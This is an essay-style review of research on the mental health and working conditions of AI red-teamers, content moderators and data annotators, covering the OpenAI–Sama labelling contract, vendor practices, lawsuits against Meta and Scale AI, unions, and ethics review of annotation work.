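Zhang and colleagues gathered the most detail on professional red-teamers. They surveyed 67 content workers and interviewed 22 people, seven of whom were red-teamers. The red-teamers in the survey spent a median of 15 hours a week on the content, with a median unbroken stretch of 1.5 hours a day. Across the whole survey sample, 61% spent 30 to 40 hours a week on it, and the median unbroken stretch was 3.5 hours. The researchers think red-teamers' hours were shorter because the job was still new and often wasn't full-time. Several interviewees expected the workload to grow, and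 one described a team that was always overbooked.

People who spent more hours a week on the content slept worse (*r* = 0.357), and so did people who worked longer without a break (*r* = 0.430). Each association is moderate and corresponds to about 13% of the variation in sleep for weekly hours and 18% for unbroken hours. With 67 people, the gap between the two correlations could easily be chance, so we can't conclude that breaks matter more than total hours. We also can't draw conclusions about red-teaming in particular, since most of the sample did moderation.

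Gauthier and colleagues found no such link between moderators' daily hours and their symptoms, perhaps because their sample covered a narrower range of hours. The two teams also measured different outcomes, and sleep may suffer before someone has enough symptoms to score highly for PTSD. Sleep quality in the 2023 survey averaged between fair and good, and nightmares and intrusive thoughts were rare.

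The workers' protective tools were mostly designed for pictures and video. Blurring doesn't help with text, which eight of the nine red-teamers worked with. Tools that could help with text were often missing. Of the 67 workers, 26 had no software to group similar items, and 23 had no automatic verification or guidelines. Workers also didn't always use the tools they had, and 24 could turn off video but never did.

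Red-teamers had one tool of their own, a prepared list of prompts to run through the model. One interviewee found this reassuring because they could think, "okay, I didn't come up with this". The list eases the guilt of inventing abuse, but someone still has to write it, and developers may already have fixed the weaknesses that a familiar list would expose.

Everyone surveyed reported having access to professional support such as therapy, and 48 people had used it. They included five of the nine red-teamers (56%), compared with 74% of everyone else, but the gap would have disappeared if two more red-teamers had used it. Interviewees gave different reasons for not using support. One didn't feel affected enough, and another said that wellbeing sessions weren't for vendors' staff, which seems to conflict with the survey answers. A third, who red-teamed occasionally, was content with a walk or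 a game of Tetris afterwards, but thought support should perhaps be compulsory for someone doing more than six hours a day.

These answers make it hard to know what it means when nobody uses the counselling on offer. Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024), in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, criticise organisers who declared red-teaming events safe because nobody had used the therapists on call. They point out that people may stay away because of stigma, insecure jobs or performance targets. But some people don't need a therapist after an afternoon of red-teaming. Organisers would learn more from an anonymous questionnaire a few days later than from the number of appointments.

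### What is different about playing the abuser

Moderators see abuse that other people have written, but Gillespie and colleagues describe how a red-teamer may have to play a harasser or sex trafficker, work out what such a person would try, and then read the results to judge how harmful they are. A red-teamer might also pose as someone with a history of eating disorders who wants dieting advice, to see whether the model gives dangerous answers. Preparation can be unpleasant too. One of the people Zhang and colleagues interviewed read white supremacist blogs to learn how their writers used language, and then discussed it with colleagues.

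Red-teaming also differs from moderation in how skill relates to guilt. A skilled moderator removes abuse from a website, while a skilled red-teamer causes a machine to produce it. Evan Selinger and Brenda Leong, who had done red-teaming themselves, wrote in the Boston Globe in 2024 that if red-teamers had a motto, it would be "The more sinister your imagination, the better your work." Zhang and colleagues found that the better people were at red-teaming, the worse they could feel about themselves.

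Pendse, Gergle and colleagues (2025), in *When Testing AI Tests Us*, call this "interactional labor" and argue that it carries a particular risk of moral injury. They start from research on people who caused harm rather than witnessed it. American veterans who had killed in war had more PTSD symptoms than other veterans, even after researchers adjusted for how much violence the veterans had seen. Slaughterhouse workers also have high rates of depression and anxiety.

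Pendse and colleagues argue that red-teamers can be harmed even though they don't kill anybody and know they are typing to a machine. Their evidence is a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which volunteers gave electric shocks to a computer-generated learner. The volunteers knew she wasn't real, but their bodies still showed signs of stress. The reaction was weaker, though still measurable, when they communicated with her only by text.

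This is the most relevant comparison, because much red-teaming is done in text. It supports the claim that pretending to hurt someone can be stressful at the time. It doesn't show that the stress lasts, or that it becomes the kind of guilt that changes how people see themselves. The studies of veterans do concern lasting symptoms, but those symptoms followed real killing.

Some evidence also suggests that moral injury isn't widespread in content work. In a workshop, Zhang and colleagues showed 14 content workers a list of 11 problems from the survey and interviews and asked whether each was accurate. Moral injury was one of the three that got the least agreement. But 13 of the 14 described themselves as moderators, annotators, designers or managers, and the other was a volunteer AI tester. With only one tester, the workshop can't show whether moral injury mainly affects red-teamers, as the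 theory predicts, or is less common than the interviews suggested.

The evidence on red-teamers' mental health is narrower than the writing about it can suggest. Pendse and colleagues say that red-teamers report poor sleep, intrusive thoughts and constant watchfulness, but the study they cite, by Zhang and colleagues, described these symptoms among content workers in general. Gillespie and colleagues rely on the same study for their evidence of moral injury. All three works share an author, the Microsoft researcher Jina Suh. The concern may still be valid, and Gillespie and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical research. But the case for a distinct injury in red-teamers is based on a few interviews, some first-hand accounts like the Boston Globe article, and analogies with other jobs.

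The cheerful feedback from Anthropic's crowdworkers and the guilt that professionals described in interviews may both be accurate. The crowdworkers chose their own topics and could stop at any time, while one of the professionals had to produce material about child endangerment as part of the job. A person can also enjoy outwitting a chatbot and still feel bad afterwards about how they did it. Occasional red-teaming on self-chosen topics is probably tolerable for most people, and regular work on assigned topics is probably riskier, but none of these studies compared the two directly.

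### Remedies from the stage, the clinic and the war zone

If the harm comes partly from playing a role, protections designed for viewers will miss some of it. Pendse and colleagues therefore looked at how other professions protect people who play roles, of which actors are the closest match. Some actors who played patients with depression or cancer for medical students to practise on began to notice similar symptoms in their own lives. Drama teachers recommend "de-roling", routines that help performers separate themselves from a character when they finish. Debriefing is a conversation with others about what it was like to play the role.

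The table gives the main suggestions, with the form each might take for a red-teamer.

| Borrowed from | Practice | Version for red-teamers |
|---|---|---|
| Actors | De-roling after a performance | Think of the abuser as a separate person; use a different computer profile or chat program for attacks |
| Actors | Group debriefing | Discuss how an attack felt as well as how it worked |
| Therapists | A varied caseload | Switch between projects, or between red-teaming and ordinary security work |
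| Conflict photographers | A personal plan for handling traumatic images | Write down one's own warning signs, such as drinking more or feeling sick, and cut back when they appear |
| Conflict photographers | A ritual before and after viewing | Imagine putting on a raincoat, or bulletproof glass in front of the screen |
| Content moderators | News of what the work achieved | Report which safety features came out of a red-teamer's attacks |

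Pendse and colleagues didn't test de-roling, debriefing or reminders of the work's impact on red-teamers. They propose randomised trials to see whether these reduce distress after a session. A company could easily run such a trial by randomly assigning half its red-teamers to a 15-minute debrief at the end of each session, then comparing the two halves on a standard distress questionnaire after a month or two.

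Until someone tests these measures directly, debriefing has the best indirect support, because moderators in surveys who talked to colleagues were less distressed. A varied workload also makes sense because it reduces the time each person spends on abuse. There is little reason to expect much from imagining bulletproof glass, though it is harmless and free.

Some of the proposals could be awkward in practice. Actors often have a separate room where they can step out of a role, while many red-teamers work at home. Red-teamers also tend to be under confidentiality agreements. Pendse and colleagues suggest that people from different companies could still talk about their feelings, since the agreements may not cover those. A contractor would need to be fairly confident that their own agreement doesn't before joining in.

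Pendse and colleagues also recommend that organisations present red-teaming as "bearing witness" to what AI could do to vulnerable people, or as a creative skill to be proud of. Both descriptions are fair, and they may help red-teamers who worry that being good at the work shows bad character. But used alone, this approach would leave red-teamers with the same exposure and make them responsible for feeling good about it. Pendse and colleagues want secure employment and better healthcare alongside the coping strategies.

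### Who gets the work

How much choice a red-teamer has depends heavily on who they work for. Gillespie and colleagues note that companies' own staff usually have secure jobs but may not be able to refuse a red-teaming request. Outside experts sometimes red-team for software credits or prestige. More than 2,000 volunteers attacked chatbots at the DEF CON hacker conference in 2023, and the organisers made it simple enough for children to take part. Volunteers can quit at any time, but they get only the support the organisers decide to provide. Companies are also outsourcing more of the work to vendors, often overseas.

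Identity matters more in red-teaming than in most content work because red-teamers draw on their own lives for ideas. A woman who has been harassed online for years will probably think of attacks that a team of male engineers would miss. Companies have good reason to want people from the groups that models insult or stereotype. One red-teamer interviewed by Zhang and colleagues said that a team shouldn't be "full of white guys", but also warned that repeatedly seeing offensive material about oneself can have a long-term effect.

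To study how organisations handle this, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China for *Organization Matters*. The interviewees did red-teaming or worked closely with it, and included engineers, product managers and outsourced staff. All had dealt with harmful output from AI models. The researchers found that vulnerable red-teamers were often marginalised and that risks to vulnerable users could go unnoticed until after a product's release. They trace these problems to resistance and inertia inside the organisations. They also cite earlier research on AI ethics work, in which companies tended to leave such tasks to women and minority staff as low-status extra duties, sometimes to the point of burnout.

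The study didn't measure anyone's mental health, so it can't show that people from targeted groups suffer more. Its participants were also young, averaging 26, and only two were women. More than half had been red-teaming for less than a year, which is too short to show much about long-term effects. The findings are more useful as a warning about who might get the worst assignments and have the least say over them.

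De-roling would probably do little for these workers. A gay red-teamer who spends the morning getting a model to produce homophobic abuse can stop playing the abuser at lunchtime, but still belongs to the group being abused. It would help more for members of the targeted group to advise on which attacks to try and judge a small sample of the replies, while colleagues run the attacks and read the rest. The team would still get most of the benefit of their knowledge, and they would read far fewer insults about themselves.

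## What are conditions like at vendors, and who is liable?

Conditions differ between vendors, but workers in several countries report low pay, tight quotas, insecure jobs and counselling they can't get or don't trust. Vendors and their clients dispute much of this. It is unclear who has to pay when a worker becomes ill. Facebook settled a large American case in 2020, but a Kenyan court had not decided the main claims in a similar dispute by April 2026, almost four years after the first moderator sued.

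### How the contract chain works

An AI developer or platform usually hires a vendor, which hires the workers. The developer decides what needs labelling, supplies the rules, and agrees on a price and volume with the vendor. The vendor uses these to set wages and daily quotas. Workers normally have a contract only with the vendor, so they can't easily bargain with or sue the company that designed the task.

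The price a developer pays a vendor has to cover wages, offices, managers, counsellors and the vendor's margin. Unless the developer also pays for time in counselling, the vendor loses income whenever a worker leaves the review queue to see a therapist. Workers may also lose their jobs when the developer's contract ends.

Developers want secrecy, partly for good reasons such as protecting users' private posts, and vendors impose it on workers through non-disclosure agreements (NDAs). Vendors also usually choose the counsellors, whose jobs therefore depend on the managers a worker may want to complain about.

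### OpenAI and Sama, 2021 to 2022

The best-documented example of labelling for an AI safety filter began in November 2021, when OpenAI started sending tens of thousands of text passages to workers in Kenya employed by Sama, a San Francisco company that marketed itself as an "ethical AI" business. Perrigo's (2023) Time magazine article, *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, is based on hundreds of pages of internal documents, including payslips, and interviews with four of the roughly three dozen workers.

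OpenAI wanted a classifier to detect abusive text in ChatGPT's replies before users saw them and to help remove such text from the training data of later models. To train the classifier, OpenAI needed labelled examples of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence, and Sama set up a team for each subject. Some passages described child sexual abuse, torture or suicide in graphic detail. They ranged from about 100 words to well over 1,000.

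The workers and the two companies disagreed about several of the basic facts.

| | Workers and documents | Sama | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-home pay per hour | $1.32 to $1.44 for junior staff, up to $2 for senior staff | $1.46 to $3.74 | Sama managed pay |
| Passages per nine-hour shift | 150 to 250 | 70 | OpenAI set no productivity targets |
| Counselling | Rare and unhelpful; two workers said they could only join group sessions | Individual and group sessions with licensed therapists, available at any time | Understood that Sama offered one-to-one counselling |
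| Limits on exposure | All four said the work had scarred them mentally | Ended the project early | Understood that exposure had a limit and that workers could opt out without penalty |

The pay figures have better support than the quotas, because Perrigo saw payslips, while three workers told him about the higher quota. Junior staff earned a basic salary of about $170 a month, plus a bonus of around $70 because the material was explicit. Anyone who moved to milder work would have lost the bonus, which was 29% of the two combined. The minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was then $1.52 an hour.

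OpenAI agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour, six to nine times what the workers took home. Sama replied that this rate also covered infrastructure, benefits and the salaries of quality analysts and team leaders. But even by Sama's own figures, workers took home only 12% to 30% of the rate.

At 250 passages a shift, the top of the workers' range, a worker with no breaks would have just over two minutes for each. Reading a 1,000-word passage at 240 words a minute takes more than four minutes, so that pace is possible only if most passages were short or workers skimmed them. At the lower quota of 70, they would have nearly eight minutes per passage.

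The contract's value gives a rough idea of how much each person read. OpenAI said the partnership was worth about $150,000 in the end, which pays for 12,000 hours at $12.50. If 36 people shared those hours equally, each worked about 37 nine-hour shifts. Each person would then have read about 2,600 passages at the quota Sama gave, or between 5,600 and 9,300 at the quota the workers reported. The Aegis2.0 annotators read about 3,700 unsafe dialogues each, so the Sama workers may have had a similar load or a much heavier one.

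One worker told Perrigo that he had recurring visions after reading about a man having sex with a dog in front of a child. His account shows that text alone can cause intrusive visions. But nobody assessed the workers clinically, and four accounts are too few to show how common such effects were on the project.

The accounts of counselling may be partly compatible, since a worker can have the right to see a therapist at any time and still not go because managers want more passages labelled. But one worker also said that managers had repeatedly refused requests for individual sessions, which contradicts Sama's answer. OpenAI said it took the mental health of its contractors' employees seriously, but it described what it had understood about Sama's support and mentioned no checks of its own.

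OpenAI kept some control over the labelling, since only it could decide what a label meant. In March 2022 a worker whose shift Sama managed asked OpenAI's researchers how to label a story in which a rape victim later appears to consent. The document that Perrigo saw contained no reply.

In February 2022, Sama delivered a pilot batch of 1,400 sexual and violent images, for which OpenAI paid $787.50. According to a billing document, some of them fell into OpenAI's category for child sexual abuse. Sama said it cancelled all its projects for OpenAI because OpenAI had added instructions about illegal categories after the work began. OpenAI blamed a miscommunication, and said it had never wanted images of child abuse and hadn't opened the ones in question.

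Employees said their managers had instead attributed the cancellation to a Time article that month about Sama's moderation work for Facebook. The contracts ended eight months early. This ended the workers' exposure to the content, but Sama moved most of them to lower-paid projects without the $70 bonus, and others lost their jobs. One worker recalled telling managers that the labelling was "a way to provide for our families".

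### What African moderators say about their employers

The interviews by Abdelkadir and colleagues show in more detail how vendors treat people. The researchers, several of whom had been moderators, chose the 15 interviewees from their survey sample to cover different countries, platforms and vendors, and partly because they had given detailed written answers. This selection suits a study of how problems arise, but it can't show what share of vendors have them.

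Many of the problems began with recruitment. Interviewees said that job descriptions mentioned things like customer service or translation, and that they learned what the work involved only during training. One said that even the training videos weren't violent. By the time they found out what the job was, many had moved to another country for it and couldn't afford to move again.

Migrant workers arrived on short permits that their employers were supposed to replace with longer ones, but some permits expired first. One moderator said that his heart would "fail" whenever he saw a police officer, and others couldn't take the annual trip home that the vendor was supposed to fund. Workers who depend on their employer for the right to stay in the country are badly placed to refuse a disturbing task.

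Quotas also took up time that moderators could have used to recover. Vendors tracked the share of each shift that moderators spent active in the system. A TikTok moderator described finishing about 20 reported videos, finding the queue empty, and refreshing the page for the rest of the hour to keep this figure up. The vendor could have let people rest during that time without losing any work. Another moderator said the vendor blocked YouTube even during breaks.

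The NDAs forbade people from naming the platform, the location of the office or the kinds of content they saw. This made it harder to confide in friends, and former moderators struggled to explain to new employers what they had been doing. One believed that vendors had blacklisted him for suing his previous employer. Most people could not afford outside therapists on their low pay, so the vendor's own counsellors were often the only ones they could talk to.

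Distrust of counsellors may have been a bigger problem than a shortage of them. One interviewee estimated that two therapists, each holding 20-minute sessions for seven hours a day, could see 42 of more than 200 people on shift. At that rate, everyone could have a session about once a week, or about once every seven working days if sessions lasted 30 minutes. The interviewees wanted independent therapists from outside the company, because more sessions wouldn't stop leaks to managers.

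Some counsellors tried to help. One former moderator said a therapist passed complaints to the head of the wellness department, but had to be careful not to anger senior management. People who returned to their home countries after the job got a phone number for therapists in Kenya, but one woman in South Africa couldn't afford the international calls.

Platforms may not hear about any of this from their vendors. Moderators said platform staff stressed wellness in training, but vendors then left no time for it. When the platform's representatives visited, vendors chose quiet employees to meet them. One moderator said a project manager would follow a visitor to the toilet to keep workers from speaking to him. If that is typical, an announced visit is a poor way for a client to check on conditions. Another moderator complained directly to platform representatives and said nothing changed.

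The survey gives only a weak measure of how much the choice of vendor matters. After adjustment for other factors, people who had worked for the outsourcing company Concentrix scored 4.8 points higher on a wellbeing scale from 7 to 35, but their distress wasn't reliably different. Meta and TikTok moderators didn't differ reliably on either measure after the same adjustment. According to the paper, the researchers dropped vendor from the analysis because it overlapped with other variables, but it appears in the results.

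The companies describe their treatment of workers very differently. Facebook told Time that it requires vendors to "provide industry-leading pay, benefits and support". Sama defended its record again in April 2026, when Meta ended a large contract in Nairobi and Sama announced 1,108 layoffs. According to Citizen Digital's *Samasource to fire 1,108 employees*, Sama said its teams received living wages, full medical benefits and on-site counselling from licensed practitioners.

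### Data workers in the United States

Insecure work also exists in richer countries. For the Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, the union's Alphabet branch and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 American data workers and interviewed 15. They rated, tested and corrected AI systems, and many probably rarely saw graphic material. The union campaigns for such workers, and people with complaints may have been more willing to take part.

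The median worker earned $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year. About two thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid for that time. Three unpaid hours a week would reduce the median worker's effective pay to about $13.60 an hour, and eight would reduce it to about $11.80.

Only 23% had health insurance from their employer, so an annotator in the US who becomes ill from the work may also have to pay for treatment. And 87% said they were regularly given tasks they hadn't been adequately trained for. That could harm the data as well as the worker, since an untrained annotator will find it harder to label an ambiguous threat correctly.

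### Who has to pay for the harm?

A worker who sues may have to prove that the job caused the illness, that a company failed in a legal duty, and that the company in court is the one that owed it. Outsourcing makes the last point especially hard to prove. The vendor signed the employment contract, but the client often has more money and designed the work.

The table lists the main cases and how far each has got.

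| Case | Main claim | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| Scola v. Facebook, US | Moderation caused psychological injury | Settled in 2020 for $52 million |
| Sick-leave case, Barcelona | A moderator's illness came from work | Decided for the moderator in January 2024 |
| FIST v. Telus and Meta, Barcelona | Mass layoffs were retaliation | Heard in September 2026, with no date set for a decision |
| Motaung v. Sama and Meta, Kenya | Exploitation and mental harm | Can go ahead in Kenya; main claims undecided in April 2026 |
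| About 185 moderators v. Meta and others, Kenya | Unlawful dismissal and mental harm | Temporary orders in 2023; main claims undecided in April 2026 |
| Six contributors v. Scale AI, US | Disturbing AI tasks caused psychological injury | Allegations filed in January 2025 |

#### The Facebook settlement

Selena Scola, who had moderated Facebook posts through a vendor, sued Facebook in California in 2018. In May 2020, Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to current and former moderators at its vendors in four states. About 11,250 people were eligible, so the average was about $4,600 each before legal fees. Everyone would get at least $1,000, and people with a diagnosis such as PTSD could claim up to $50,000.

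The terms also required that moderators at the vendors have access to weekly individual sessions with a licensed counsellor and to monthly group therapy. Vendors had to screen applicants for resilience and tell workers how to report violations to Facebook.

The Facebook settlement shows that a client can agree to enforceable rules about counselling at companies it doesn't own, which weakens the argument that a developer has to leave such matters to its vendor. The settlement didn't cover moderators overseas, and it isn't a court's finding that Facebook caused the injuries.

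#### The Spanish cases

A Barcelona court ruled in January 2024 that a moderator's psychiatric sick leave was caused by his work for a Meta contractor, not by an ordinary illness. This classification can bring better sick pay and makes it easier to argue that moderation can cause psychiatric illness. The court wasn't deciding whether Meta had been negligent, so the ruling doesn't make Meta liable for other moderators' illnesses.

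That contractor, the Canadian company Telus, laid off 2,062 people in Barcelona in 2025 after Meta ended its contract. The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026) reports that a small union, FIST, is challenging the layoffs in court and wants them cancelled. FIST calls the layoffs retaliation. It says that more than half of the workers had already begun legal action because pay varied with the language they moderated, and that others had sued over the psychological toll.

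Lawyers for Meta and Telus said the reasons were economic, and Meta's lawyer described the companies' relationship as "purely commercial". The larger unions had agreed to the redundancy package. The timing alone doesn't prove retaliation, because a client may end a contract for many reasons. But the case shows how much power a client has over jobs for which another company is formally responsible.

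#### The Kenyan cases

Daniel Motaung, a former Facebook moderator at Sama, sued the vendor and Meta in 2022. A group of about 185 moderators brought a second case in March 2023, after Sama announced it would stop moderating content. According to *Kenya*, the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's timeline of the second case, the moderators allege that their redundancies were a punishment for organising, and that Meta told its next vendor, Majorel, not to hire anyone from Sama. Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no authority over a foreign company and that it didn't employ the moderators.

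The moderators won an early ruling on June 2, 2023, when Judge Byram Ongaya found that Meta was their primary employer and Sama was its agent. Mwananchi's *Inside the intriguing fight for Meta content moderation jobs* quotes him as saying that Meta's companies "owned the job and, therefore, had the obligation to provide the job". One of his reasons was that moderators reviewed posts in Facebook's own software, according to the legal blog Conflict of Laws. He ordered Sama to keep paying the moderators and Facebook to provide medical and psychiatric care.

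In *Huge ruling in Kenyan court threatens global model of outsourced content moderation* (2023), Foxglove, a British campaign group that supported the moderators, called the ruling probably the first of its kind in the world. If other courts followed its reasoning, many AI developers could become responsible for annotators who work in their software and under their labelling rules. But the judge issued his orders while the main case was pending, so they didn't settle it.

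The orders also did less for the moderators than they had hoped. Settlement talks with Meta began in August 2023 and collapsed, as eNCA's *Sacked Kenya moderators say mediation with Meta collapses* reported. The moderators said they hadn't received the pay the court had ordered. In December 2023, a different judge ruled that Meta and its contractors were not in contempt, because they had done what they thought was lawful, according to DW's *Kenya*.

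Meta lost its appeal over the Kenyan courts' authority in September 2024. The next step came in April 2026, when the court ordered a Meta director and several other witnesses to answer questions about their written statements. Capital Business' *FB-owner faces Court setback as Kenyan Judge summons executives* (2026) reports that the moderators dispute Meta's claim that it had no part in hiring or dismissing them. The court also refused Sama's request to dismiss Motaung's amended claim. None of these orders decided whether the companies had exploited the moderators or made them ill.

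The moderators have medical evidence. Abdelkadir and colleagues cite a December 2024 Guardian report that more than 140 had been diagnosed with severe PTSD. If all of them were among the roughly 185 claimants, at least three quarters of the claimants had that diagnosis.

People who are ill have more reason to sue, so this share doesn't apply to moderators in general. The court also has to decide how much the job contributed to each illness and which company should pay.

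Reports differ widely on how much money is at stake in a Kenyan case against Facebook. ABC News' *Facebook loses jurisdiction appeal in Kenyan court* puts the claim at $1.6 billion, or more than $8 million per person. Mwananchi's *Kenyan judge declines to suspend case against Facebook* puts it at 25.9 billion shillings, roughly $200 million or $1.1 million per person. The lower per-person figure is closer to the claim in a separate Kenyan suit, which Muthoni's *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* reports as about $930,000 for each of 30 former moderators.

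Perrigo (2026) reports in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* that Sama told creditors it was winding down and selling its assets because of the lawsuits. A court can still rule against a company in liquidation, but there may be little money left to pay the moderators if they win. This makes it much more important whether Meta also counts as their employer.

#### Suits by AI annotators

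In January 2025, six people who had done AI training tasks for the data-labelling company Scale AI sued it in California. They alleged that the company had them write or assess prompts about violence, suicide and child abuse without adequate warning or support, and that some of them developed PTSD or depression. Scale said it gave advance notice of sensitive content, let people opt out and offered wellness programmes.

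Other contributors to Scale's projects have accused it of underpaying them by wrongly classifying them as independent contractors rather than employees. This classification also affects injury claims. Employees in the US can usually claim workers' compensation, an insurance scheme for injuries at work, while contractors usually can't. In return, employees generally give up the right to sue their employer for negligence. Annotators who count as contractors would keep that right, but would have to prove that the company was at fault.

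### What unions and sourcing standards can enforce

More than 150 people who had worked on content for Meta, TikTok's owner ByteDance and OpenAI formed a moderators' union in Kenya in May 2023. A union can recruit members, publicise abuses and support lawsuits as soon as it exists, but it generally needs a collective agreement with an employer to make enforceable changes to pay or quotas. Outsourcing makes such agreements less useful, because the vendor that signs one may not control what the client pays, and the client can move the work to another vendor.

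UNI Global Union, an international federation, published protocols for moderation work in 2025. It asks companies to limit exposure, set realistic quotas and provide mental health care that continues after people leave. A company has to follow the protocols only if it accepts them in a contract or collective agreement, or if a law imposes the same rules. Unions can still use them as a list of demands in negotiations.

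Kenya's Data Labelers Association represents AI annotators. In *'AI Is African Intelligence'*, Koebler (2026) interviewed the association's secretary general, Michael Geoffrey Asia, who used to spend eight hours a day labelling pornography frame by frame. After each shift he posed as an AI companion in sexual chats with strangers. He described insomnia, PTSD and damage to his marriage. The association wants better pay, benefits and mental health services, and an end to harsh NDAs. It can press companies for these changes, but they have no duty to agree.

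Clients can also adopt sourcing standards, which are rules about working conditions at their suppliers. OpenAI belonged to the Partnership on AI, a coalition that has criticised the precarious conditions of data workers, but membership didn't prevent the disputes at Sama. A standard is easier to enforce when it is part of the vendor's contract, because the client can then withhold payment or leave. Workers usually can't enforce a contract between two other companies, so a client relying on such a contract would need to give them a confidential way to report violations. It would also have to pay for the time they spend in counselling and on breaks.

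Outside inspections can improve conditions somewhat even without legal force. Fairwork, a research project at the University of Oxford that scores companies on working conditions, assessed Sama in 2023 and 2025. It recorded 22 changes or new commitments, including revised contracts, salary floors and complaints procedures. It still gave Sama only 3 points out of 10, one each for pay, conditions and contracts, and none for management or worker representation.

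Fairwork's visits may have encouraged those changes, although Sama was also facing lawsuits and bad publicity at the time. The liquidation now ends whatever workers had gained from the changes. Ngugi (2026), in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health*, reports that The Oversight Lab, an African human rights group, wants Kenya to regulate outsourcing more tightly. Unlike a commitment from one vendor, a law could also cover the company that takes over the contract.

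## When does research ethics review protect annotators?

Ethics review protects annotators most reliably when a university team is studying the annotators themselves. If the annotators only label text, the team may not need a review, however disturbing the text is, and commercial labelling rarely gets one. Under American rules, whether a project needs review depends on what the researchers want to find out. Reviewers consider the risk to the people involved only once a project qualifies for review.

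### Two tests in the Common Rule

An institutional review board (IRB) is a committee, usually at a university, that examines plans for research on people before the research starts. Researchers describe what they will ask participants to do, what could go wrong and how they will get consent. The board can ask for changes, such as a clearer right to stop participating, before it approves the study.

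American universities formalised this system after the Tuskegee study, in which researchers left 399 Black men with syphilis untreated in order to observe the disease. *Beyond Fair Pay* (Shmueli, Fell and colleagues, 2021) explains that the Belmont Report of 1978 then set out the principles that boards still use: respect for people's choices, benefits that outweigh the risks, and a fair sharing of both. The federal regulation based on these principles, known as the Common Rule, binds institutions that accept federal money or agree to follow it. Nearly all American universities apply it to every study of people, whoever funds the research.

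A project needs review only if it is research and involves a human subject. *Resolving the Human Subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers* (Kaushik, Lipton and London, 2023) discusses both definitions. Research is a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". A human subject is a living person "about whom" a researcher obtains information. The researcher must either get that information by dealing with the person and then use or analyse it, or handle private information that identifies them.

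Suppose a university team pays crowdworkers to mark comments as toxic or harmless and trains a classifier on the labels. The team wants to publish a method that others can use, so this is research. But the labels describe the comments, not the annotators, so on a strict reading the annotators aren't human subjects and no ethics board has to review the project, however many threats they read.

Small details can change that answer. The crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk gives researchers an ID for each worker, linked to the worker's name and bank account. Shmueli and colleagues argue that these IDs are identifiable private information, and that a team that collects them needs at least an initial review. A team that stores only untraceable pseudonyms can avoid collecting this information, even though its annotators read the same comments. The wording of the question also matters, because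 asking what people think about something usually produces information about those people, according to University of Washington guidance. Asking annotators whether a comment offends them might therefore produce such information, while asking whether it is a threat probably wouldn't.

If a vendor's staff did the same labelling for a company's product, the project would usually not count as research, because the client wants a working filter rather than generalizable knowledge.

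A study of how annotators' backgrounds change their labels meets both definitions. In *ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025), 828 people in the United States rated posts about eight groups, including Muslims, women and Black people. Annotators who belonged to the group a post was about disagreed with the other annotators on 27.5% of the posts. To find this out, the researchers had to analyse information about the annotators, such as their religion and sexuality.

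A university survey of annotators' distress is an even clearer case because it studies the annotators' feelings directly. A company that runs such a survey only to manage a project might not be doing research. Universities have an awkward incentive not to ask annotators how they are, because a team that only has people label abuse may not need a review, while a more careful team that also studies their distress does.

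Neither definition depends on how much harmful content a person views. The ModelCitizens annotators gave an average of about 48 ratings each, and about 40% of the posts were toxic, so a typical annotator saw roughly 20 toxic posts. The Aegis2.0 annotators each read about 3,700 unsafe dialogues. Yet at a university, the ModelCitizens work would have to go to a board, while the Aegis2.0 work might not.

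### Subjects or extra staff?

Kaushik and colleagues defend the strict reading. They argue that many annotators are best understood as extra research staff, because they do work that researchers sometimes do themselves. For example, one team hired crowdworkers to highlight the passages that justified a label, while another team did its own highlighting. Kaushik and colleagues argue that people doing the same task should be classified the same way, so the researchers and crowdworkers should either all count as human subjects or all be considered research staff.

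The reason to choose "neither" is that researchers who label their own data don't seem to be experimenting on themselves. They are preparing materials for a study of something else, and the information they provide isn't about them. If providing information were enough to make someone a human subject, every member of every research team would be one, since they constantly give each other information that ends up in the research. Kaushik and colleagues think this would be absurd.

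Kaushik and colleagues want annotators' protection to come from rules on employment and workplace safety, but many crowdworkers have little protection of that kind. A researcher who labels her own data has a salary, chose the project and can put it aside for a week. Someone paid by the item may have none of these advantages. Kaushik and colleagues answer a similar objection by saying that contracts can change what people are owed without changing the kind of activity they are doing. That is a fair reply if the question is how to classify the work, but it leaves no one responsible for checking the risk to crowdworkers who read abuse.

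Shmueli and colleagues call it a grey area whether such crowdworkers are human subjects, and warn that requiring review for all of them could have a "chilling effect" and put universities at a disadvantage to companies. Kaushik and colleagues present them as suggesting that all such crowdworkers are human subjects, which is less cautious than their actual position. But Shmueli and colleagues see more cases for review than Kaushik and colleagues do. They say a hate-speech label can hint at the annotator's politics, and even the time someone takes over a task, which Mechanical Turk records automatically, may be information about them. They consider the risk of revealing something sensitive highest when workers write their own text. That would include red-teamers, whose attacks may draw on their own experience of abuse.

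I would expect boards to disagree about such cases, and they do.

 

Whittier College's review board says that people who answer questions about things, products or policies might not be human subjects, and gives the example of students asked about cafeteria menus. Under Loyola University's guidance, any project that surveys or interviews people and publishes the results counts as human subjects research. The same toxic-comment project could therefore need review at Loyola but not at Whittier.

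### How splitting a study avoids review

Kaushik and colleagues also found a loophole in the Common Rule. A researcher who collects information about people and analyses it in one study needs a review. If one team collects the data and another analyses it, possibly neither team needs one, because the first never studies its annotators, and the second never interacts with them and receives only anonymous records.

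This has happened with ordinary language datasets. Several teams hired crowdworkers to write questions and released the results with an anonymous code for each worker. Another team used the codes to show that models trained on some workers' questions did poorly on other workers' questions, and trained a model to guess which worker had written a text. A single team doing both the collection and the analysis would have needed a review. A team could also exploit the loophole on purpose by submitting the two as separate projects.

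The loophole matters more when the work is unpleasant, because removing names protects workers from later embarrassment but not from what they had to read or write while the researchers collected the data. When Ganguli and colleagues released Anthropic's red-teaming dataset, they gave each participant an anonymous number and published the attacks so that others could analyse them further. An outside researcher could use the numbers to study who wrote the most racist attacks without contacting a red-teamer.

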